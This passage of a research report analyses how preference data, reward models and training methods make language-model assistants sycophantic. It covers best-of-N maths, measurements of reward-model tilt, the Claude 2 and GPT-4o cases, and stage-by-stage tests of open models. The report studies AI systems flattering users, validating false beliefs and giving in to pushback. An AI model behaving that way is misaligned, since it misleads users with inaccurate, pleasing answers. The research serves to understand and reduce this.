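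Best-of-$N$ uses only the ranking of the scores, so a tiny bias in them can have a large effect. Suppose every answer that agrees with the user scores higher than every correction, by however little. If 40% of the model's answers agree with the user, best-of-4 selection returns an agreeing answer 87% of the time, because a correction wins only when all four answers are corrections. If 2% agree, best-of-32 selection returns an agreeing answer 48% of the time. In practice the scores of the two groups overlap, so the rate of agreement would rise more slowly with $N$.

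### Winning most of the votes is not enough

The 60% example gave every mixed pair the same vote. When the votes vary, agreement can win a majority overall and still have a lower average score. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 65% of the votes on four-fifths of the mixed pairs and only 5% on the rest. Its total share is

$$0.8\times 65\%+0.2\times 5\%=53\%$$

but its average log-odds are

$$0.8\times 0.62+0.2\times(-2.94)=-0.09$$

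The log-odds that raters prefer an answer fall steeply as its share of the vote approaches zero, so a few comparisons that the agreeing answer loses heavily can outweigh many that it wins narrowly. Shapira and colleagues prove the stronger result that the agreeing answer can win almost every vote while the reward still tilts against agreement. Counting how often raters prefer the agreeing answer therefore doesn't show whether training will make the model agree more or less.

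The average log-odds don't reliably show the direction either, except when the pressure is weak. The covariance depends on $e^{\beta r}$, so the highest scores have most of the influence when the pressure is strong. In the example, what happens next depends on why agreement did so badly in a fifth of the pairs.

One possibility is that a fifth of the agreeing answers are terrible, such as ones that blame wet hair and then recommend antibiotics. Training soon stops the assistant from writing these, leaving agreeing answers that beat corrections 65% of the time. If the model starts out agreeing 40% of the time, agreement falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point at very weak pressure. Above a pressure of about 0.1, it rises past its starting point, reaching 50% at pressure 1 and 77% at pressure 3. The 77% is higher than the 69% in the first example, even though agreement won more of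 the votes there.

The other possibility is that a fifth of the corrections are excellent, perhaps because they explain the facts clearly and kindly. Training then moves the assistant towards those corrections, and agreement falls at every pressure. At pressure 1, it falls from 40% to about 14%. The vote totals and average log-odds are the same in both cases, so to predict what training will do, a researcher needs the scores of individual answers, especially the best ones in each group.

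### What the mathematics assumes

Shapira and colleagues analyse an idealised version of training. The reward model learns from unlimited votes and can give any score to any answer. Training then reaches the exact optimum for each prompt separately. The main results also treat every answer as either agreeing or not agreeing.

The tilt equals $B$ only if raters' choices also fit the Bradley–Terry rule, under which score gaps add up. If one answer leads a second by 1 point and the second leads a third by 1, the first must lead the third by 2. Votes pooled from raters with different beliefs and tastes may not follow this rule. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with four answers in which $B$ is positive, at 0.316, but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores give agreeing answers a *lower* average, by 0.066.

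They also prove that the direction is safe if the misfit is small. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average error in the vote shares that the reward model predicts for mixed pairs, and suppose that no actual or predicted share is below $\delta$ or above $1-\delta$. Then

$$\text{reward tilt}\;\geq\;B-\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

If $B$ is 0.405 and the shares lie between 10% and 90%, the theorem guarantees a tilt towards agreement only when the average error is below 3.6 percentage points. This is a demanding standard, but a reward model with a larger error may still have the tilt.

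The assumption that each prompt stands alone is probably the least realistic. A real reward model has to apply what it learned from one prompt to others, and agreement may be much easier for it to detect than truth. Suppose users are right in 80% of their messages and raters almost always choose the accurate answer. When the user is wrong, these raters reject agreement, so $B$ is strongly negative and the theory predicts less sycophancy. But if the reward model can't distinguish users who are right from users who are wrong, it learns only that agreeing answers beat disagreeing ones 80% of the time. It would fit this by scoring agreement ln(80/20), or about 1.39, higher on every prompt, including those where the user is wrong. The reward tilt would then be large even though the raters had no bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues worried about this kind of dataset, in which most of the agreement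 is warranted.

When training pushes very hard for high scores, the assistant may find answers that score well for reasons no rater would endorse. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites work by Gao and colleagues in which training against an imperfect reward model eventually made the assistant worse by the standard the reward model was meant to represent. It also cites similar results for methods that train the assistant directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model.

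### Measuring the tilt in real reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. They took questions from collections such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA and added a hint of what the user believed. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In other prompts, the user challenges an earlier answer by asking whether the assistant is sure. For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that put accuracy first. They then compared the average scores the reward models gave each group.

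Answers that agreed with the user had a higher average score than corrections on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, so corrections scored higher on most prompts. The share favouring agreement was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Whether training would raise sycophancy overall depends on the size of the score gaps and how often the starting model agrees, which a count of prompts doesn't measure.

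The measurement has some weaknesses. The two groups of answers came from different instructions, so they may also differ in tone and length. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gap could reflect a reward for an encouraging style. A higher score for agreement would also not always be a mistake, because in one of their prompt templates the user suggests the correct answer, and one of their sample prompts asks for the assistant's favourite colour.

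They then checked whether the tilt predicts behaviour. They divided the prompts by the direction of the tilt and applied best-of-$N$ selection to the ordinary answers of a different model. As $N$ grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts with a tilt towards agreement and less sycophantic on the others. The method partly builds in this result, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers. But the test does show that a tilt measured on answers written under instructions carries over to answers another model writes without such instructions, which the theory doesn't guarantee.

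Shapira and colleagues also found that an existing open-source assistant was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it. But in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) found that the preference stage raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

The reward models in that tilt measurement are small and fairly old. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the one that then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. In the earlier measurement, a reward model might have favoured the user's wrong answer simply because it couldn't identify the right one. To address this, Fein and colleagues kept only questions on which the reward model scored the correct option highest when the user suggested nothing. They then added a suggestion from the user and scored the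 options again.

| Reward model | Sided with the user's wrong suggestion | Sided with the user's correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B (leaderboard leader) | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

The ideal figure in the first column is zero. When the user suggested a wrong answer, even the best reward model dropped its original top-ranked answer in about a quarter of cases. Some of these switches may not be sycophancy. A weak reward model gets some questions right by luck, and almost any change to the prompt could alter its ranking. This is a particular concern for DeBERTa, which favoured wrong suggestions about as often as correct ones. It is a less likely explanation for AllenAI-Llama-8B, which favoured nearly every correct suggestion and more than half of the wrong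 ones. A reward model that scores agreement as a sign of quality would produce roughly this pattern.

Fein and colleagues also looked for a single direction in the reward models' internal activity that represented agreement with the user. Removing it did not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems. The reward models seem to use much of the same internal signal for warranted agreement and sycophancy, although a more complicated method might separate the two.

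These are all multiple-choice or short factual questions with a suggestion attached. They provide little evidence about bias in personal advice, where the experiments with people found the clearest preference for agreement.

### The Claude 2 preference model

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues ran the earliest detailed tests of a commercial reward model, the one Anthropic used to train Claude 2 (they call it a preference model). Anthropic had trained it on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness, so its scores did not come from human labels alone.

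Sharma and colleagues scored answers to the 266 misconceptions they had also shown to crowdworkers. The sycophantic answer scored higher 95% of the time than a correction that told the user she was wrong without saying why. It usually scored lower than a correction with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored higher 45% of the time. The 95% figure exaggerates the reward for agreement because the sycophantic answers were the same unusually persuasive ones the crowdworkers saw, while the corrections were short and unexplained. The difference between the two results suggests that an explanation matters a great deal, which fits the earlier example in which a minority of excellent corrections was enough to turn training against agreement.

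The researchers then applied pressure in two ways and tracked several kinds of sycophancy. In feedback sycophancy, an assistant praises a piece of writing more when the user says she likes it. In answer sycophancy, it becomes less accurate when the user suggests an answer. In mimicry, it goes along with a user who names the wrong author for a famous poem.

Answer sycophancy and mimicry both fell under best-of-$N$ selection from up to 32 answers by an earlier Claude model. Feedback sycophancy and mimicry rose during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, so mimicry moved in opposite directions under the same reward model. The starting models were different, which can matter a lot, as the table of pressures shows. Reinforcement learning also changes the assistant on many kinds of prompt at once, so a habit learned elsewhere could spread to questions about poems. The theory leaves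 this out because it treats each prompt separately. Sharma and colleagues say that the effect depends on details of the training method that they did not isolate.

Even if sycophancy falls, the reward model may still be biased, because a better one might have reduced it further. To check this, the researchers made a second version of the reward model by adding a request for truthful answers to the start of every conversation it scored. Best-of-$N$ selection with the original consistently gave more sycophantic answers than selection with the second version.

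"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also reports a harder test, in which a model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 answers to each misconception and the Claude 2 reward model picked the best one. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the picked answers were sycophantic. A hypothetical scorer that always favoured the truth would have left about 25%, presumably because for some misconceptions none of the 4,096 answers corrected the user. The Claude 2 reward model therefore often scored a sycophantic answer above the truthful ones available.

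Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so the reward model can't have caused all of it. But sycophancy remained afterwards, and Sharma and colleagues argue that a reward model that strongly penalised it should have removed it.

### Do reward models exaggerate what people prefer?

In the examples so far, the reward model has mostly reproduced the raters' bias, and training has amplified it. A reward model could also learn a stronger preference for agreement than people have. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and had GPT-4o produce two versions of an answer to each. One version validated the user's view and echoed her language, and the other did neither. They then compared the choices of people with those of four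 open-source reward models and three language models acting as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

The majority of human raters chose the sycophantic version about half the time. The reward models gave it the higher score slightly less often, while the language-model judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time.

The paper's best-known figures give a different impression because they are averages over five features, and the other four are length, lists, jargon and vagueness. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an average correlation of +0.36 between a biased feature and a reward model's choice, compared with −0.12 for people. On length, the reward models did differ from people, giving a padded answer the higher score 60% of the time, while people chose it 34% of the time.

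The reward models also disagreed with the human majority on about 40% of the sycophancy pairs. This is weak evidence about the models' quality, because a model can't reliably match a majority that is close to random. Three people judged each pair, and after the researchers removed ties, an average of 74% of raters sided with the majority. If the raters had tossed coins, the average would have been 75%. The raters may have had no real preference, or some may have enjoyed the flattery while others disliked it.

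Even the contrast with the judges needs care, because a judge that answers consistently can look more biased than it is. Suppose that on every pair, 60% of people would choose the sycophantic answer. A majority of three raters would choose it 65% of the time. A reward model that had learned the 60% perfectly would score it higher every time, because the model gives the higher score to whichever answer most people prefer. Counting wins therefore exaggerates any consistent preference, however slight. To compare the strength of the preferences, researchers would need to compare the gap between the model's scores with the share of people who choose each answer.

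The distinction matters less when developers use a judge's choices as training labels, as they now often do, because the labels record only the winner. Suppose judges choose the agreeing answer on 80% of pairs where people would have split evenly, and the reward model learns only this overall rate. Its tilt would be 1.39, compared with zero from the human labels. At pressure 1, an assistant that started by agreeing 40% of the time would go up to 73% with the judges' labels and stay at 40% with the human ones. (This assumes that the judges' taste for validation extends to false beliefs, which Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test.)

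A reward model can also exaggerate a weak preference in human labels if it relies too much on a feature that is easy to detect. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* cites an example from image recognition, in which Zhao and colleagues found that classifiers associated certain activities with one gender even more often than their training images did. When an image is ambiguous, the more common pairing is usually the best guess, but a classifier that always guesses it will predict that pairing more often than it occurs. Similarly, a reward model that can't determine whether an answer is true may rely on whether it agrees with the user, which is easier to detect.

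*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes a controlled test of this kind of shortcut. The researchers added the sentence "Yes, you are right." to the start of a set share of the training answers, for example 40%, which made it a strong but unreliable clue to which answer had won. They then tested the reward models on new pairs, both unaltered and with the sentence added to the losing answer. The standard Bradley–Terry reward model proved vulnerable and was generally the least accurate of those tested, even on the unaltered pairs, particularly when many training answers had contained the sentence. A fixed opening sentence is far easier for a model to detect than agreement in ordinary prose, so the test shows that reward models can learn the shortcut, but not how strongly they rely on it when nobody has deliberately added the clue.

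## How much of assistants' sycophancy comes from preference data?

Biased preference labels can make an assistant more sycophantic, but assistants also learn from other material. Developers first train a model to predict text, mostly from the web, then to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and only then train it on preference data. Researchers disagree about how much of an assistant's sycophancy comes from that last stage. The best-known evidence that it matters is a ChatGPT update, but OpenAI changed several things at once in that update. The main evidence that it matters little comes from small open models, but these were trained on preference labels from AI systems, so they can't show what human raters contribute.

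### The case for preference data, and the GPT-4o update

Shapira and colleagues point out that sycophancy often gets worse during preference training, which is meant to improve a model's behaviour. They argue that training can only amplify a habit that already earns higher reward, so the cause must lie in the human choices used to train the reward model. They concede that earlier evidence is "mostly observational" and often doesn't separate the effects of the reward and the training algorithm.

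On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. On April 27 the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" when adjusting the model's default personality, without allowing for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) reported that the update had also added a reward signal made from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI said that such feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem.

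But the same update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined. The company had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Neither account reports a test of removing the changes one at a time, and restoring the old version undid them all at once.

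OpenAI also said that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It did not say what that signal consisted of. If it included raters' comparisons, then those comparisons had been helping to limit the sycophancy that users' thumbs-up clicks encouraged. Thumbs-up clicks are author-coupled labels, so the incident fits the conjecture that such labels favor sycophancy more than other labels do. It is much weaker evidence about paid raters who compare answers to a stranger's message.

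User approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but users in small trials seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks and followed the users' preference. A company that chooses between versions of a model by user approval can end up with a sycophantic one even if it never trains on thumbs-up clicks.

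### Sycophancy after each stage of training

The GPT-4o update added sycophancy to a model that already had some, and OpenAI's accounts don't explain where the earlier sycophancy came from. Yang and colleagues looked for the origin of sycophancy in three models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion). All three went through direct preference optimisation (DPO) or a close variant. DPO trains the assistant, without a separate reward model, to make the winning answer in each pair more probable relative to the losing one.

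Yang and colleagues gave every version the same three tests. SycEval measures how often the model abandons a correct answer to a maths or medical question when challenged with a wrong one. In the Perez test, a user describes their opinions and then asks for the model's view. A score of 50% would mean the model sided with the user as often as against them. ELEPHANT measures validation, indirectness and framing.

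| Test | Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Perez | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Perez | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
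| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Every score after fine-tuning was already at least 92% of its level after preference training. Scores rose in four of the nine comparisons during preference training, by an average of 4.2 points, but the average change across all nine was about +0.3.

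The results for personal advice are especially hard to attribute to preference training. When people answered ELEPHANT's open-ended advice questions, 19% of their replies validated the user. The three models validated the user in 22% to 30% of replies before fine-tuning and 65% to 84% afterwards. Preference training then lowered the rate in two models and raised it in one, each time by less than six percentage points.

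The 92% figure slightly understates the preference stage's contribution. On the Perez test, a model with no leaning would score 50%, so only the part of a score above 50% reflects sycophancy. For Tülu 3, that part grew from 34.8 to 42.0 points during preference training, so 83% of the final amount was already there after fine-tuning. Several scores were also so high after fine-tuning that they had little room to rise.

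Some individual changes were larger than the averages. ELEPHANT includes Reddit posts where the forum judged the poster to be in the wrong. On these, preference training made OLMo 3 more validating by 14 points and more indirect by 18, but made it accept the poster's framing 17 points less often. The OLMo 3 score in the table includes only the change in validation.

The largest late increase came after preference training, when OLMo 3's score on the Perez test rose by 11.7 points in its final training stage. Yang and colleagues describe this stage as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers. Fixing only the preference labels would not have addressed this increase.

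### Milder pushback shows a larger effect

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, tested the same versions of OLMo 3 and found that preference training made the model much more sycophantic. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly at first. A simulated user then objected in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately." OLMo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after fine-tuning and 32% of the time after preference training. Tülu 3, by contrast, became slightly less sycophantic after preference training, as it had on SycEval.

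The two tests probably disagree about OLMo 3 because SycEval applies more pressure, which leaves less room to see an increase. Its rebuttals name a specific wrong answer, and the strongest ones support it with an invented journal article. After fine-tuning, OLMo 3 already gave in to 87% of the rebuttals on medical questions, and preference training lowered this rate by 4.5 percentage points. On maths questions, the rate was 47% after fine-tuning, and preference training raised it by 6.6 points.

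Blank and colleagues then looked for the cause in OLMo 3's preference data. For nearly half of the pairs, the developers had used a method called delta learning. A large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every winning answer, and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every losing answer. Nobody compared the answers, because the developers assumed the large model's was better. A model trained on these pairs alone gave in 35% of the time, while one trained with the winners and losers swapped gave in 0.6% of the time.

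A search of the whole preference dataset found only 11 conversations in which a user corrected a fact, and the assistant never wrongly gave in. Winning and losing answers agreed with the user about equally often, roughly 6% of the time. When exactly one answer endorsed a user's false premise, it won only 10.6% of the time. Training on these labels still produced a more sycophantic model.

Blank and colleagues explain this through the score that DPO implicitly gives each answer. If one model writes all the winners and another all the losers, the score that best accounts for the labels is

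$$r(y)=\ln\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

where $p_C(y)$ and $p_R(y)$ are the probabilities that the winners' model and the losers' model would write answer $y$. Anything the large model does more often than the small one gets a positive score, including things that never appear in the data. Qwen3-32B gave in to pushback 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, so giving in would score about ln 22.5, or 3.1.

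Across 15 models trained on answers from different pairs of source models, this log-ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in sycophancy. The correlation doesn't prove the explanation, because larger models tend to be both more sycophantic and more capable, and the trained models may have picked up something else that comes with size. But it suggests how human labels could spread sycophancy even if the raters are unbiased. If Chatbot Arena voters correctly pick the better of two models' answers, and the better model also gives in more easily, an assistant trained on their votes could learn both traits.

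### Looking for sycophancy inside the training data

Yang and colleagues also tried to measure how much sycophancy each training dataset contains. They gave each model 450 questions in which a user states an opinion and asks for a choice between A and B. For each question, they recorded the model's internal activity once with the letter that agreed with the user and once with the other letter. The average difference between the two recordings gave a direction in that activity, which they treated as the model's representation of sycophancy. They then ran samples of the training data through the model and scored each example by how far the model's activity pointed in that direction.

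Fine-tuning and preference examples had similar average scores. Preference examples scored higher in OLMo 3, fine-tuning examples scored higher in Tülu 3, and the two were equal in SmolLM3. But the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all used for fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues conclude that most of the exposure to sycophancy probably happens during fine-tuning.

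The scores are a doubtful measure of sycophancy. The highest-scoring dataset for OLMo 3 consists of maths word problems. In a typical example, a farmer called Mr Johnson doubts a news report that cows have become 15% heavier and decides to weigh his own herd, and the answer explains the calculation without flattering him. Yang and colleagues noticed that high-scoring examples often contain named people and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly track a friendly style.

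They tested whether the direction affects behaviour by adding it to the models' activity while they answered 20 new prompts. An AI judge then rated the answers for sycophancy on a 100-point scale. The ratings rose by 26.5 points for SmolLM3 and 20.2 for Tülu 3, but by only 0.8 for OLMo 3, well within the margin of error. Adding a direction at a different layer of OLMo 3 raised them by 7.2. At high strength, adding the direction also made models answer "Agree" even when the user wanted them to disagree.

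Comparing average scores also doesn't account for the fact that preference training teaches models the difference between the winning and losing answers. Two highly sycophantic answers would teach no sycophancy if they were equally sycophantic. In all three models, winning answers scored higher than losing ones on average. If the direction does represent sycophancy, preference training was pushing the models towards sycophancy, despite using far fewer examples.

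### Who labelled the preference data?

Yang and colleagues describe preference training as using pairs labelled by people, but the models' own reports describe pairs produced or judged by AI models. *Tulu 3* (2024) calls its preference data synthetic, and according to Blank and colleagues, a GPT model judged all the answers. *Olmo 3* (2025) combines the delta-learning pairs with pairs judged by GPT. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) reused the Tulu 3 preference data for ordinary answers and added pairs from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B for answers with written-out reasoning.

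Human raters didn't choose the winners in any of the three main preference datasets. The title of Yang and colleagues' paper, *Don't Blame The Preferences*, fits AI-labelled preferences in these models, but the study could not have detected whether human raters favour responses that agree with them or feel socially comfortable. Two of the models also shared much of their preference data, so the nine comparisons are not fully independent.

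The AI judges had learned from human preferences, so some human bias might have reached their labels indirectly. But their labels look quite different from human ones. In OLMo 3's data, the answer that endorsed a false premise won about one time in ten. In HH-RLHF, when the Meta team's grader flagged exactly one answer for inappropriate agreement, human raters preferred that answer 58% of the time. The two measures aren't identical, but the gap is too wide to treat one kind of data as a substitute for the other.

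Yang and colleagues scored one set of human choices, 1,000 pairs of Reddit replies from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. The reply that Reddit users preferred scored higher on the sycophancy direction in about 52% of pairs. That is only slightly more than half, and the measure may not capture sycophancy. They also did not train a model on these choices.

### Where the fine-tuning examples came from

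If fine-tuning teaches sycophancy, it matters who wrote the examples. Tülu 3 generally kept an existing answer if a person or a leading model such as GPT-4o had written it. If the answer was missing or came from a weaker model, GPT-4o wrote a new one. For SmolLM3, Qwen3-32B wrote examples with reasoning in areas that had too few of them.

OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o, partly to give answers that users like. A small model that imitates GPT-4o may copy habits that GPT-4o learned from human approval. In a stage-by-stage test, those habits would appear during fine-tuning, even if human preferences originally caused them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence because the companies don't publish their training methods.

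Human approval also influenced which examples the developers kept. The Tülu 3 team compared mixtures of fine-tuning data by their results on benchmarks including AlpacaEval, which uses an AI judge as a proxy for human preferences. This influence may start before fine-tuning, since OLMo 3 was trained on the Tülu 3 fine-tuning examples as plain text in the preceding stage.

None of this proves that raters' preferences caused the sycophancy. Ordinary writing contains plenty of politeness and agreement, and the models often gave in to pushback even before fine-tuning, though they also produced many garbled answers then. A cleaner test would be to fine-tune two copies of the same model, one on answers written by people and the other on a commercial assistant's answers to the same questions, and compare how often each copy gives in.

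### Do small open models stand in for commercial ones?

Yang and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to larger models. Size itself seems to matter, since larger models in the same family were often more sycophantic in tests by Blank and colleagues. The training method may matter more. SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 were each trained with a single pass through 169,000 to 273,000 preference pairs. Reinforcement learning against a reward model can apply much more optimisation pressure, which would magnify the effect of any tilt in the reward. Some kinds of sycophancy increased when Anthropic trained Claude 2 this way.

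Commercial models also differ widely. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models from five companies on messages that called for some correction or caution. The share of answers that agreed inappropriately ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across the models. All five companies presumably train on preference data, so using it doesn't necessarily make an assistant sycophantic. Their other practices, or how they collect and use the labels, must matter a great deal.

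Some sycophancy also depends on the text in a model's context when it answers. When the Meta team placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 points on average, without any further training. A profile of a different person made little difference. With the user's own profile, the increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, so a model's training may determine how much a profile affects it.

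### Agreement pressure without human raters

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also showed that AI judges can make models sycophantic even when nobody has asked them to reward sycophancy. They started with 3,602 values from real conversations with AI, such as empathy and responsiveness, and picked 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. Claude Opus then wrote a scoring rubric for each value. Its instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics required it anyway. The one for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

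For every value, the researchers also made a rubric that rewarded its opposite. They trained a separate copy of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on each of the 40 rubrics. The prompts came from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, but an AI judge scored the new answers, so the training did not use the original raters' votes.

After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of tests, compared with 36.93% for models trained on the opposed rubrics, a difference of 2.95 points. Training with a judge that had no particular value to reward produced a rate of 37.89%. The difference was positive for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. The overall difference was 0.34 points after ten steps and was still growing when training ended, which is consistent with amplification.

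The 2.95-point effect is small compared with the 38% that the neutral judge produced, so the rubrics account for little of this model's sycophancy. It also doesn't estimate what happens in ordinary training, because the researchers had chosen the values to find an effect. When they picked 20 values at random, some raised inappropriate agreement and others lowered it. Still, replacing people with AI judges would not by itself remove the problem. An AI judge has no embarrassment to avoid and no stake in the user's belief, but training against its scores can increase sycophancy if a developer asks for "supportiveness" and the rubric defines that as agreement. Instructions to human raters might have a similar effect if they describe a good answer in the same terms.

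### What the two sides disagree about

Much of the dispute comes from asking different questions. Shapira and colleagues ask what preference training does when raters favour agreement, and conclude that it can make a model more sycophantic. Yang and colleagues ask how much of the final sycophancy was there before preference training, and find that, in their three models, nearly all of it was. Both can be right, because a model could already be quite sycophantic before preference training and biased labels could then make it more so.

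The studies disagree more directly about what counts as a cause. Sharma and colleagues' argument about Claude 2 implies that preference training has failed even if it leaves sycophancy unchanged, because a good reward model would have reduced it. Blank and colleagues' experiment with swapped labels shows that preference training can nearly eliminate one kind of sycophancy, though training a model to imitate a much weaker model would presumably make its answers worse. Yang and colleagues focus more on where sycophancy first appears. They want developers to start with pre-training and fine-tuning data, and they suggest that developers' choices of data may contribute more to sycophancy than users' preferences do. But if those data include answers from assistants that learned to please people, the two explanations overlap.

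The remaining disagreement is over how much sycophancy human raters' bias adds to a model under commercial training conditions, which neither side has measured. Researchers could measure it by collecting two sets of labels for the same answer pairs, one from ordinary raters and one from raters who had first seen verified facts and agreed on when a user needs correcting. They would then train a copy of the same fine-tuned model on each set, with the same method and at several levels of optimisation pressure. If the copy trained on ordinary labels were no more sycophantic than the other, Yang and colleagues' conclusion would extend to human preferences. If it were much more sycophantic, and the gap grew with optimisation pressure, raters' bias would be a major cause even in a model that was sycophantic to begin with.

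## What do the labels measure if raters are biased?

In an experiment that compares ordinary raters with informed ones, a label is supposed to record which response is more accurate. Developers also use labels as evidence of what is useful, what people like and what is good for users. A bias can make a label unreliable for one of these purposes but not for another, so judging whether a preference dataset is valid requires knowing its purpose.

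### What a developer might read into one choice

Suppose a rater chooses answer A, which agrees that wet hair caused the user's cold. A developer might conclude that A is more accurate, that it is more useful to the user, that the rater likes it more, or that it serves the user's considered interest (she would still want it after learning the facts and thinking it over). Self-agreement and social comfort affect these conclusions differently.

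| Conclusion drawn from the choice of A | If the cause is self-agreement | If the cause is social comfort |
|---|---|---|
| A is more accurate | Wrong: the rater believes a false claim | Wrong: the rater may know that A is false |
| A is more useful to the user | Doubtful wherever usefulness depends on the facts | Doubtful: comfort is useful, but the rater may overrate it |
| The rater likes A more | Sound | Mostly sound |
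| The user would want A on reflection | Doubtful: the rater doesn't know what the user would learn | Doubtful: the user may prefer brief embarrassment to a lasting mistake |

Both answers recommend rest and fluids, so A is about as useful as B today. A is less useful next winter, when the user, still believing that wet hair causes colds, dries her hair carefully but shares a cup with a friend who has a cold. A rater who shares her belief can't see this problem, and one who wants to spare her embarrassment may see it but give it too little weight.

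Neither bias does much damage if the developer only wants to know what raters like, because raters really do prefer responses they believe or find more pleasant. The exception is a rater who would want the truth herself but picks the more comfortable response because she assumes the user would rather not hear it. Her label records a guess about the user's feelings rather than her own preference.

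### Raters can agree and still be wrong

A label is valid if it measures what the developer thinks it measures. Labels are reliable if they agree when the comparison is repeated, whether by the same rater on another day or by different raters. Labels need some reliability to be valid, because labels chosen at random measure nothing. But reliable labels can still be invalid as evidence of accuracy. A rater who has believed the wet-hair story since childhood will choose A today and again next month, and so will other people who grew up with it.

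Agreement between raters is a common check on data quality. If each rater independently chooses A with probability $p$, two raters agree when both choose A or both choose B:

$$P(\text{two raters agree})=p^2+(1-p)^2$$

Two randomly chosen raters agree about 90% of the time if 95% of all raters choose A, and exactly as often if only 5% do. The agreement rate shows how one-sided the votes are, but not whether the majority is right.

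Taking a majority vote doesn't solve this, because it amplifies any mistake that most raters share. In the earlier example, each of five raters had a 60% chance of choosing A, and the majority chose it 68% of the time. If the raters judge independently, that figure is the chance that three, four or five of them choose A:

$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2+5(0.6)^4(0.4)+(0.6)^5=0.683$$

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of possible groups of three and four raters, respectively, who could choose A. If each rater has only a 40% chance of choosing A, the same sum gives a 32% chance that the majority chooses A, so voting helps.

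| Chance that one rater chooses A | Chance that two raters agree | Chance that A wins among 5 raters | Chance that A wins among 101 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 40% | 52% | 32% | 2% |
| 60% | 52% | 68% | 98% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A real dataset contains both easy pairs and misleading ones, and adding raters can make its labels worse overall. Suppose raters choose the wrong answer 20% of the time on half the pairs and 60% of the time on the other half. A single rater is wrong on 40% of all pairs. A majority vote of five raters is wrong on 37%, but a majority vote of 101 is wrong on 49%, because it is right on nearly all the easy pairs and wrong on nearly all the misleading ones.

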